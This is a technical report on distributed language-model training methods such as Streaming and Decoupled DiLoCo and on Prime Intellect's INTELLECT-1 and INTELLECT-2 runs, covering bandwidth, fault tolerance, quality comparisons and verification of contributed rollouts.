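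In its largest comparison by number of tokens, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Synchronous and streaming training both ended with a loss of 2.45. Synchronous training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and would have taken 1,097 hours over a 1-gigabit link. Streaming training exchanged 11 terabytes and would have taken 8.75 hours over the same link, compared with 6.75 hours if bandwidth were unlimited.

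The Streaming DiLoCo paper also simulated how much bandwidth would keep chips busy 95 percent of the time. For models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, synchronous training needed roughly 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, while Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement barely grows with model size because larger models take longer per step, which leaves more time to exchange data while computation continues. The real training experiments stopped at 4 billion parameters and mostly used two workers, so the results for 10 and 100 billion parameters come only from simulation.

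Streaming also reduces the memory DiLoCo needs on the chips. DiLoCo has to store the last synchronized parameters and the outer momentum, which adds two-thirds to the memory a worker needs for the model and its optimizer. The streaming version can keep most of this data in ordinary computer memory until the fragment it belongs to is synchronized. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the extra memory needed on the chips would be about 2 percent.

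### What extra workers cost

In the 2023 experiments, adding workers also added compute, which makes it hard to tell how much efficiency is lost to the splitting itself. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, kept the total number of tokens fixed as workers were added. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with one, two, four or eight workers and an exchange every 30 steps. They searched for the best settings for each combination, used the results to predict settings for 4 and 10 billion parameters, and trained models of those sizes to check the predictions.

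The table gives the change in loss compared with synchronous training, so a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | One worker | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

A single worker has no others to exchange updates with, so the improvement in that column comes entirely from the outer momentum. Adding workers raises the loss, but less so in larger models. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale, though the results for the largest models support this less clearly than those for the small ones. With four workers, the gap calculated from the published losses is 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion,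 so the gap had stopped shrinking. This could be due to noise or to predicted settings that weren't ideal.

A percentage of loss doesn't convey how much compute a developer would need to make up the difference. The study's fitted formula allows a conversion. It gives the loss as approximately

L = 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × K^(0.0116)

for N parameters and K workers. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with N². To cancel the effect of K workers, a developer would have to multiply the compute by K^(2 × 0.0116/0.0985), or about K^0.24. That comes to 1.6 times the compute for eight workers and about 9 times for 10,000. Epoch AI, which reads the same study slightly differently, puts the cost at about 1.5 times for eight workers and, if the trend continued, 6 times for 10,000.

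The figure for 10,000 workers is extrapolated a long way from eight workers. Even the estimate for eight may be too high for large models, since the formula assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size. At 2.4 billion parameters, the measured gap of 1.1 percent corresponds to only about a quarter more compute than synchronous training. A company that treats each of a few large sites as one worker would therefore need modestly more compute, while a project that links thousands of home computers could need much more.

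More workers also allow a larger total batch, which partly compensates. DiLoCo handles large batches better than synchronous training, which gets worse quickly as the batch grows, so DiLoCo can take fewer, larger steps and use more chips at once. Larger models lose less quality when workers synchronize less often.

Later research attributes the penalty to conflicts between the workers' changes. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), Horoi, Thérien and colleagues found that DiLoCo still falls behind synchronous training at equal compute as workers or inner steps increase. They replaced the simple average with a technique for merging separately trained models. It splits each layer's combined pseudo-gradient into independent directions of change and gives them all the same strength so that a few don't dominate. This narrowed the gap substantially in tests with up to 128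 workers and models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Synchronizing rarely reduces the bandwidth needed, but every worker still has to take part in each exchange. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, note that a ring all-reduce runs only as fast as its slowest link, and that one broken link can abort it. They instead average across all workers in the background while training continues, so that workers wait only for a lighter exchange, such as one between pairs, or for none at all. This leaves the copies of the model slightly different. They tested the method on models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters.

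In April 2026, Google stopped requiring the workers to keep pace with one another at all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of independent workers, called learners, and a central *synchronizer*. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips and holds the official copy of the parameters and the outer momentum. The workers never wait for it.

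In the experiments, Google's team divided each model into 24 fragments of similar size and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. An exchange goes as follows:

1. After each step, every worker reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of workers, the *quorum*, has reported. In most experiments the quorum was a single worker.
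3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others. This is the *grace window*.
4. It collects the fragment from the workers that reported, combines their changes and applies the outer update.
5. It sends the new fragment to all workers, which overwrite their own version and continue training.

The grace window has a limit because the whole exchange has to finish within two training steps. The spare time is

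spare time = 2 × (step time) − (time to reach the quorum) − (time to synchronize).

If steps take 5 seconds, a quorum is reached after 3 seconds and synchronization takes 4 seconds, the spare time is 3 seconds. The synchronizer waits for slow workers during only part of that time, to be safe. A slow worker that reports before the wait ends still contributes, and no chip sits idle during the wait.

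Workers that have processed more data get a larger say. The weight of each is

tokens × (tokens / steps).

Suppose one worker has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. A slower worker that has taken 12 such steps counts half as much. A worker that has taken 24 steps of half a million tokens each, perhaps after half its chips failed, counts a quarter as much as the first, because smaller batches give noisier results.

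Simple averaging also shrinks the update, because the workers' pseudo-gradients point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out. With eight workers, the average is only about 35 percent as long as a typical pseudo-gradient. The length changes with the number of workers that report, so the right settings for the outer update would too. The synchronizer therefore averages lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 workers, this clearly improved the results over simple averaging.

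When a worker fails, the synchronizer gives it a weight of zero and continues. After a short interruption, the worker resumes with slightly outdated parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long one, it copies the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy worker in the background. New workers can join in the same way.

But this flexibility makes the result depend on chance differences in timing. A repeated run would combine different workers at different moments and produce a different model. Google had relied on exact repetition to catch faulty chips when training Gemini Ultra. To make exact repetition possible again, the synchronizer logs every exchange, failure and recovery, and engineers can replay the log to reproduce the run bit for bit.

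### Simulated failures

The main purpose of the new design is to keep chips productive when hardware fails. Google's team measured this by goodput, here the share of the chips' total capacity that does useful work. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The table shows the goodput in their simulations.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
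|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, drops failed chips and continues | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight workers | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 workers | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88 percent with 27 percent. The 27 percent is for training that stops at each failure. The Gemini 2.5 run already used *elastic* software, which drops the failed chips and continues, so elastic training's 58 percent is the fairer comparison. The advantage is also much smaller at 150,000 chips, where elastic training already reaches 88 percent. These figures are predictions for clusters that the team didn't have, and its physical experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

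The announcement's bandwidth figures also come from a simulation. For a model of 5 billion parameters trained across eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips busy 95 percent of the time, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 gigabits per second and synchronous training needs 198. The 0.84 figure also assumes 4-bit exchanges. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits per second, so the method alone cuts bandwidth about 60-fold, and compression cuts it a further fourfold. In a separate test on a model of 2 billion parameters, 4-bit exchanges raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but 2-bit exchanges raised it by 32 percent.

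### Model quality

To compare quality, Google's team actually trained modified versions of its Gemma 4 models, both with Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight workers, and without it. The team then averaged the models' scores on seven text and seven vision benchmarks.

| Parameters | Tokens | Text: synchronous | Text: decoupled | Vision: synchronous | Vision: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
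| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe synchronous training and Decoupled DiLoCo as equal at every model size. The text scores support this, but the vision scores are slightly lower with Decoupled DiLoCo at all three sizes. The difference disappeared when the 5-billion-parameter model was trained for longer, on 1 trillion tokens, with vision averages of 58.7 for synchronous training and 58.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo. That run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly four times as much as the 9-billion-parameter one. Its scores barely changed when the team removed and restored workers to match simulated failures among 1.2 million chips.

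DiLoCo has not matched synchronous training in every test. In 2025 Acker and colleagues tried their own version of it on a small chatbot project and got a worse model, and further training for conversation did not close the gap. Google's team takes this as a sign that the method has to work well from the start of training.

One test of the grace window used two generations of Google's chips. The slowest workers were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added random speed differences of another 10 percent. When the synchronizer waited for all eight workers, goodput fell to 84 percent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput was 100 percent, but the average vision score dropped from 37.6 to 25.7 because the synchronizer usually combined results from only one worker at a time. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 percent.

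The team also simulated a run that used spare chips part of the time. It started with four workers and at times grew to 16, as it might if other users' demand fell at night. Training took 62 percent as long as with four workers throughout, with no loss of quality. Synchronous training with the same extra chips took 80 percent as long, because it had to pause to add them.

### A run across four US regions

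Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, which is the most direct evidence that the method works over long distances. The run used eight workers: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the connections between regions supplied 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can provide without new fiber. Microsoft's network has about 100,000 times that capacity.

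The run was about as fast as one with all eight workers in the same data center. Each exchange finished within a single training step, so the distance added almost no time. Synchronous training over the same connections was more than 20 times slower, according to the announcement.

The link-time formula gives a similar ratio. If the run used the standard 24 fragments and 16-bit numbers, each exchange involved 500 million parameters and took 3 to 8 seconds. Synchronous training would exchange all 12 billion at every step, which would take 77 to 192 seconds. The speedup therefore depends as much on the slow connections as on the method. The paper's appendix calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. With a good enough link, as in Nvidia's test, synchronous training loses little speed.

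Google did not publish the number of tokens or chips, so the run's compute is unknown. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Charles and colleagues used, it would be about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² and far below a frontier run. Google reported only the run's speed and gave no benchmark scores for the finished model.

All eight workers belonged to one company and were in one country. Douillard presents the method as an option for future models and says tightly synchronized training is highly effective for today's best models.

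## INTELLECT-1: pre-training on three continents

Google's run across four US regions used one company's chips. Almost two years before Google published that run, the startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a small model in three countries at once. In November 2024 it finished INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on chips in North America, Europe and Asia. Its founder, Vincent Weisser, says in the magazine article *I can do it with a distributed heart* (2025) that AI should not be in the hands of "one nation, one corporation". The company released the model, its training data and the code.

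### OpenDiLoCo, the forerunner

*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) first repeated Google's main 2023 experiment, with eight workers. DiLoCo ended with a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for synchronous training with the same compute, but it caught up only at the very end of the 88,000 steps. In a run half as long, the eight workers produced a clearly worse model than synchronous training. Progress may have been slower because Prime Intellect's workers started from scratch, while Google's started from a partly trained model.

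The team then trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters for 44,000 steps:

| Method | Exchange | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, a quarter of the compute | none | 11.85 |
| Four workers, synchronous | every step | 10.52 |
| Four workers, DiLoCo | every 125 steps | 10.76 |
| Four workers, DiLoCo | every 500 steps | 11.14 |

A commenter on the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release* estimated from the learning curves that DiLoCo with 125 steps needed about 20 percent more compute to match synchronous training. The team warned in a machine learning workshop abstract, also called *OpenDiLoCo*, that DiLoCo is not necessarily a replacement for synchronous training, because it uses compute less efficiently in shorter runs. For INTELLECT-1, the company chose 100 steps, which it called conservative.

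To test the method over real distances, the team placed four workers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each had eight H100 chips and ran at a different cloud company. The workshop abstract gives the number of countries as four, but the paper lists four places in three countries. The links between the workers carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. The workers computed for 67.5 minutes at a time and then spent about 5 minutes averaging their pseudo-gradients, so the exchange took 6.9 percent of the total time. The fastest worker also had to wait for the others, because the machines had the same AI chips but different processors and memory.

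This was still a small experiment. Prime Intellect's announcement, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), gives a batch size of about 8 million tokens, so a full 44,000-step run would take roughly 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 used 25 times as much compute.

### The INTELLECT-1 run

Training ran from October 10 to November 22, 2024. The model has the same design as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but with more layers. Its trillion training tokens came mostly from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with smaller amounts of general web text, code and mathematics.

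Each worker, or *node*, was a single machine with eight H100 chips. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the run started with four nodes and grew to 14, or 112 chips, in up to eight data centers. The data centers were in five countries on three continents, and 30 contributors supplied nodes over the course of the run. The magazine article puts the price of one such machine at about $600,000, so the 14 machines in use at the peak were worth around $8 million.

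Prime Intellect did not publish how the compute was divided among countries or contributors. The technical report includes a map of the nodes, but its text mentions no cities and no country other than the United States. A screenshot in The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* shows that a public dashboard displayed a map and a ranking of contributors during the run.

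One contribution is public. *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution* (Atkins, Goddard and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, gave 8,200 hours of H100 time. At the speeds the nodes reached, the run's 6 × 10²² FLOP takes 41,000 to 47,000 H100-hours, plus waiting time, so Arcee AI supplied roughly a sixth of the total.

The other contributors are hard to locate. The list on the model's download page, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), includes companies such as Hugging Face, Hyperbolic and SemiAnalysis, but most of the names are online handles like "mev_pete" and "washout_segment_0b". Even a full list of real names wouldn't show where the chips were, because someone in one country could pay for a machine in another. Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute* tells contributors to rent a machine with eight H100s through the company's own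 platform, and describes the option of connecting their own hardware as "coming soon".

### How the nodes exchanged results

Prime Intellect wrote a new training framework, PRIME, for the run. PRIME split the model's parameters across the eight chips in each node. Each chip exchanged its eighth of the pseudo-gradient only with the chips that held the same eighth in other nodes. This let nodes keep several connections open at once, which made transfers up to eight times faster on some nodes. PRIME stored DiLoCo's additional data in ordinary computer memory rather than on the AI chips.

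After every 100 inner steps, the nodes averaged their pseudo-gradients in a ring all-reduce. To shrink the transfer, PRIME turned each 32-bit number into an 8-bit code:

1. For each table of numbers in the pseudo-gradient, it computed the mean and the standard deviation.
2. It took the range from six standard deviations below the mean to six above, and cut it into 256 equal buckets.
3. It sent the bucket in place of the number. The receiving node read each bucket as the average of the values that had fallen into it.

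If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.001, for instance, the range runs from −0.006 to 0.006 and each bucket is about 0.00005 wide. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the nodes added the numbers at 32-bit precision. Each node converted the 8-bit codes it received to 32-bit numbers, added its own, and encoded the sum in 8 bits again for the next node. Together with the 100 steps between exchanges, the 8-bit codes give the 400-fold reduction in communication that the company advertises.

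Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding does less harm to pseudo-gradients than to parameters, because a pseudo-gradient contains only the latest changes. In the company's earlier experiments, 8-bit exchanges had no visible effect on the loss.

In the first days, a fast internet connection could suddenly become slow for no apparent reason, which held up the whole ring. PRIME therefore kept measuring the bandwidth between nodes and searched for the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible. Four nodes, for example, can form three different rings, and each link belongs to two of them. If the slowest link carries 200 megabits per second, it limits two of the rings to that speed. PRIME picks the third ring, even if the fastest link is in the other two.

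All traffic went through an encrypted private network built with Tailscale's software, because PRIME's communication library could not use public internet addresses. The team concluded that this network had become a bottleneck, especially between continents. Some of the delay measured in the run therefore came from the software rather than distance.

### Joining, leaving and failing

A new node first had to copy the current parameters and optimizer state from a node already in the run. The launch announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, describes a way to do this without pausing the other nodes, in which the new node skips the current round and contributes zeros to the next exchange. This worked, but the new node's loss rose briefly in its first steps. The team instead paused the whole run whenever a node joined. A transfer took 30 to 60 minutes, and new nodes arrived only every few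 days.

Each node sent a signal every two seconds to a central record of active nodes, and PRIME removed any node that had sent none for six seconds. Nodes that left on purpose sent a last message, called a "deathrattle", so the others didn't have to wait out the six seconds. When a node failed in the middle of an exchange, the rest retried the exchange without it.

One type of failure remained unsolved. Each of the eight chips in a node belonged to a different exchange group, and a fault could affect only some of the groups. The groups then had different lists of active nodes and could fall out of sync.

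Losing a single node did little damage. But when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, training became less stable, and the team went back to a saved version of the model. Saving the model took up to 20 minutes on some machines, so PRIME first wrote a copy to fast memory, let training resume, and moved the copy to disk in the background.

### What distance cost

The technical report gives timings for three configurations. In all of them, the nodes computed for about 38 minutes per round.

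| Location of nodes | Median exchange | Compute utilization | Share of chips' peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange between nodes | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Accounts of the run give different times for a global exchange. Before the run produced any results, Prime Intellect expected less than a minute. The text of the technical report gives "1 to 7 minutes" in one place and 10 minutes in another. Epoch AI uses 7 minutes, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later and larger run over the internet, gives an average of 8.3. The best figure is the measured median of 469 seconds, or 7.8 minutes, which also matches the reported utilization, since 38 / (38 + 7.8) is 83 percent. The 8.3 minutes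 might be a mean, pulled up by some global exchanges that took twice as long as the median.

Crossing the Atlantic added more than 4.5 minutes to each exchange, and including Asia added another minute and a half. A full round took about 39.7 minutes within the United States and 45.8 minutes worldwide, which is 15 percent longer. The amount of data was practically the same in each case. With 14 nodes, each node had to send about 19 gigabytes per exchange, so the median times imply speeds of roughly 1.4 gigabits per second within the US and 0.3 worldwide, while PRIME's developers had aimed for 4.

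These are observations from a live run, and the report doesn't give the number of nodes behind each row. It also has no figures for nodes in two neighboring countries, or for nodes only in Europe or only in Asia. The comparison therefore measures the effect of long and unreliable connections, and provides no evidence that borders themselves slow training.

The team's utilization figure subtracts only the time nodes spent communicating, so it is a poor measure of how much of the 42 days went into training. The final phase began at step 74,700, about 80 percent of the way through, which implies a total of about 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. Even at the global pace, 930 rounds would take about 30 days. Pauses for new nodes probably explain less than one of the other 12 days, and crashes, restarts and slow machines may explain the rest. If this estimate is right, the run spent closer to 60 percent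 of its calendar time computing.

Epoch AI points out that Streaming DiLoCo would have saved much of the exchange time by exchanging data while computing continued. Google published the method two months after the run ended.

### How good the model was

The technical report compares INTELLECT-1 with centrally trained models of similar size. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and guessing scores 25 percent. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems. The compute figures below come from the 6ND formula.

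| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²² FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 72.3 | 8.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 6.3 | 26.2 | 47.6 | 78.2 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 | 35.1 | 50.4 | 78.2 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 | 46.9 | 56.1 | 81.1 | 17.3 |
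| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 45.3 | 54.1 | 78.6 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 15.6 | 54.8 | 59.8 | 82.6 | 24.3 |

INTELLECT-1 scores higher than Falcon-7B on three of the four tests, with about the same compute. LLaMA-13B, with 30 percent more compute, scores higher than INTELLECT-1 on all four. Lidin and colleagues later retested INTELLECT-1 and LLaMA2-7B under identical conditions, with no worked examples in the prompts. LLaMA2-7B scored higher on all seven benchmarks, by 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 9 on MMLU.

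But all the other models in the table date from 2023, and INTELLECT-1 came out at the end of November 2024. Atkins and colleagues put it about a year behind the best models of its size. Newer models had typically trained on ten times as many tokens, so that gap mostly reflects how little compute the project had. Epoch AI makes a fairer comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute. Based on the published scores, it rates the two as about equally capable. This suggests that splitting the run didn't reduce quality much, although a single comparison with a small model built for programming is weak evidence.

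A proper test would have been to train the same model on the same data in one data center. Prime Intellect didn't do this, as the forum comment about the release points out, so the loss of quality from distributed training at 10 billion parameters is unknown. Differences in data make the other comparisons hard to interpret. For example, more than half of INTELLECT-1's text was educational, which may have helped it more on exam questions than on HellaSwag.

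### What remained centralized

Prime Intellect wrote the code and chose the model's design, the data and the training settings. Its staff decided when to return to a saved version of the model and when to begin the final phase, in which FineWeb-Edu made up 80 percent of the data, up from 55 percent. OpenDiLoCo had worked without a central machine, but PRIME used one because every node relied on the same central record of which nodes were still active.

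After the distributed phase, Arcee AI led post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes 16 rounds of training on example answers and 8 on preferences between answers, after which the team merged the most promising versions. The 16 rounds used between 1 and 3.3 billion tokens each, adding at most about 5 percent to the trillion tokens of pre-training. The score on GSM8K rose from 8.1 to 38.6, slightly above LLaMA2-13B's chat version, and the MMLU score rose from 37.5 to 49.9. Some of the improvement came from training INTELLECT-1 to imitate the output of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger, centrally trained model.

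In its launch announcement, Prime Intellect invited "anyone" to contribute compute, but Lidin and colleagues class the run as *whitelisted*, meaning open only to approved contributors. The rental instructions help explain the difference. Anyone with enough money could sponsor a node, but the node had to be a prescribed type of machine, rented on Prime Intellect's platform and running the company's software.

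## Reinforcement learning with rollouts made elsewhere

Every node in INTELLECT-1 did the same job, and all of them stopped every 100 steps to combine results. For its next model, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had contributors in several parts of the world run the model on math and coding problems, while one central cluster used the answers to update the parameters. This division of work is possible in *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Each attempt, called a *rollout*, is an answer or sequence of actions that the model generates and the developer then scores and uses for training.

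### From rollouts to an update

Pre-training teaches a model to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning mainly to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

INTELLECT-2 used a version of GRPO, a method from DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem (16 in this case), and a program gives each a score S, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In its simplest form, the advantage of answer i is

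Aᵢ = Sᵢ − (average score of the group).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Prime Intellect discarded such groups and kept generating until it had a full batch of groups with nonzero advantages.

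Generating rollouts suits distant machines because the workers never exchange data with one another. They also need less memory than a training node, since they hold only the parameters, about 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. Much of the work can be distributed this way because, as Epoch AI points out, memory speed limits generation, so rollouts take more chip time than updates do. A chip has to read the parameters again for each new token it generates, but in training it can process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

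### One asynchronous cycle

In synchronous reinforcement learning, generation stops during each update and resumes with the new parameters. Over the internet, contributors would sit idle during every update and every download. *Asynchronous* reinforcement learning keeps both sides busy by accepting rollouts from a slightly outdated model. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

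1. The training cluster finishes a new version of the parameters and sends it to relay servers, which pass it on in pieces. Workers start downloading before the relays have the whole file.
2. Each worker asks a central counter which step still needs rollouts, draws its problems, and generates and scores the answers.
3. It uploads the answers and scores, along with a proof that it ran the right model.
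4. Trusted machines check a sample of the uploads and pass the accepted files to the training cluster.
5. The cluster updates the parameters. By this time its own version is two steps ahead of the one that produced the rollouts.

Nearly all the traffic goes from the cluster to the workers. Each new version was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the workers, at about 590 megabits per second. In the other direction, a batch of 4,096 answers would come to only about 160 megabytes of text, even at 10,000 tokens each, or about 1/400 of one worker's download.

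INTELLECT-2's workers received more data, and more often, than the nodes of INTELLECT-1, which each sent and received about 19 gigabytes every 46 minutes. But the chips at both ends kept computing during the transfers. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, says that a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards is enough to contribute. That machine has enough memory, but on a 100-megabit connection each download would take 83 minutes. The training cluster would finish three or four more steps in that time, and the system usually rejected rollouts from model versions that old.

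Prime Intellect ran two main experiments, one with shorter answers and one with longer ones. With shorter answers, the workers had a full batch ready about 22 minutes after each broadcast ended, and the cluster took about 22 minutes to train on it. With longer answers, the times were 29 and 21 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues report very little idle time in both experiments. In the second, the workers with the fastest connections would have had to start before the broadcast ended to make up the difference.

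Outdated rollouts remain useful because a correct answer is correct whichever version of the model produced it. Before the main experiments, the team compared synchronous training with delays of up to four steps and found that the model's scores improved equally fast. But this test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and answers of at most about 2,000 tokens. The team chose a delay of two steps for INTELLECT-2 and calls for more research on longer delays.

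Training was unstable for other reasons. GRPO scales the change for each token by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the start of the update. The original method sets no upper limit on this ratio for some tokens in bad answers, so a token that had become a hundred times more likely could cause a very large update. The team capped the ratio at 4, which helped a lot. Larger models still became unstable after enough steps, and QwQ-32B, the starting model for INTELLECT-2, did so sooner than a similar model, perhaps because it had already been through reinforcement learning.

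### Checking untrusted rollouts

Prime Intellect let anyone with suitable hardware generate rollouts, a *permissionless* arrangement. A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model, choosing easy problems or cutting answers short. The company therefore used several checks:

- **The right model.** The worker records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A validator recomputes them from the finished answer and compares. This method, TOPLOC, detects altered or more coarsely rounded parameters.
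- **The right tokens.** If a small model writes an answer and the large one only produces the fingerprint, many of the tokens will be ones the large model considers unlikely. The validator looks for this pattern.
- **A proper ending.** An answer must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10 percent.
- **The assigned problems.** A formula based on the worker's address, the training step and its number of earlier submissions selects the problems, so the validator can repeat the selection.

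Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, because the validator reads the whole answer at once. The fingerprints slow the workers by about 1 percent. Contributors can't predict which files the validators will check, and anyone who fails a check is penalized and removed from the run. Prime Intellect later used an extended version of TOPLOC in a separate project that generated four million answers. According to the company's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), only 37 of them led to mistaken penalties.

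TOPLOC verifies only the calculation and has to work across different types of chips, so a valid fingerprint is no evidence of where a chip is. The company's coordinating software did receive each worker's internet address, which gives a rough location unless the contributor hides it.

Outsiders could contribute only rollouts. Prime Intellect controlled the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers and the software that assigned tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues list this central coordination as a limitation because it creates possible single points of failure.

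### Contributors and the "800+ nodes"

The technical report thanks 18 contributors by name or online handle. One, "mev_pete", had also contributed to INTELLECT-1, and at least one other appears to be a member of the team. In the newsletter *Import AI 409*, Clark (2025) also counted 18 contributors on the public dashboard shortly after the April 2025 launch, "spread across America, Australia, and Northern Europe". The rollout work therefore crossed borders, but Clark doesn't name the Northern European countries or give each region's share of the work. The location of the training cluster is also unclear.

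Epoch AI gives a much larger number, "over 800+ nodes", without explaining whether they all ran at once. The budget makes it very unlikely that they did. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), the company's chief executive puts the cost of compute at roughly $100,000 and says the hardware was H100 and A100 chips, with gaming cards to follow in the next run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $100,000 buys 50,000 hours. That would keep 800 single-chip machines running for about two and a half days, or 800 eight-chip machines for less than eight hours. Over the two weeks the experiments lasted, it would pay for an average of about 150 chips.

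The figure of 800, if it is accurate at all, is therefore almost certainly a cumulative count of all nodes that ever took part. Prime Intellect counted this way for SYNTHETIC-2, which a total of 1,253 chips joined over three days.

### What the training achieved

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect therefore carried out only the last stage of the training run that produced INTELLECT-2. Its own tests show small gains in math and coding:

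| Benchmark | Subject | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition math | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gain of 2.2 points in the first row is less than one extra problem. Prime Intellect acknowledges in its *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) that large general gains over QwQ-32B were hard to get, and suggests that a better starting model or better training tasks would help. A second goal was to let users set how long the model thinks, but the model didn't learn to follow that setting reliably.

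Even the small gains are uncertain. Kryś and colleagues cite Hochlehnert and colleagues' later comparison of reasoning models, in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They say the cause could be the distributed method or more general flaws in this kind of reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that a training cluster can use rollouts from strangers on several continents without much delay, but it does little to show that the result was worth the effort.

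### INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster

In July 2025 the company still planned to make its next reinforcement learning run a distributed one. Instead, it trained INTELLECT-3 in one cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The work, including test runs, took two months, or about 740,000 chip-hours, roughly 15 times what INTELLECT-2's budget would have bought.

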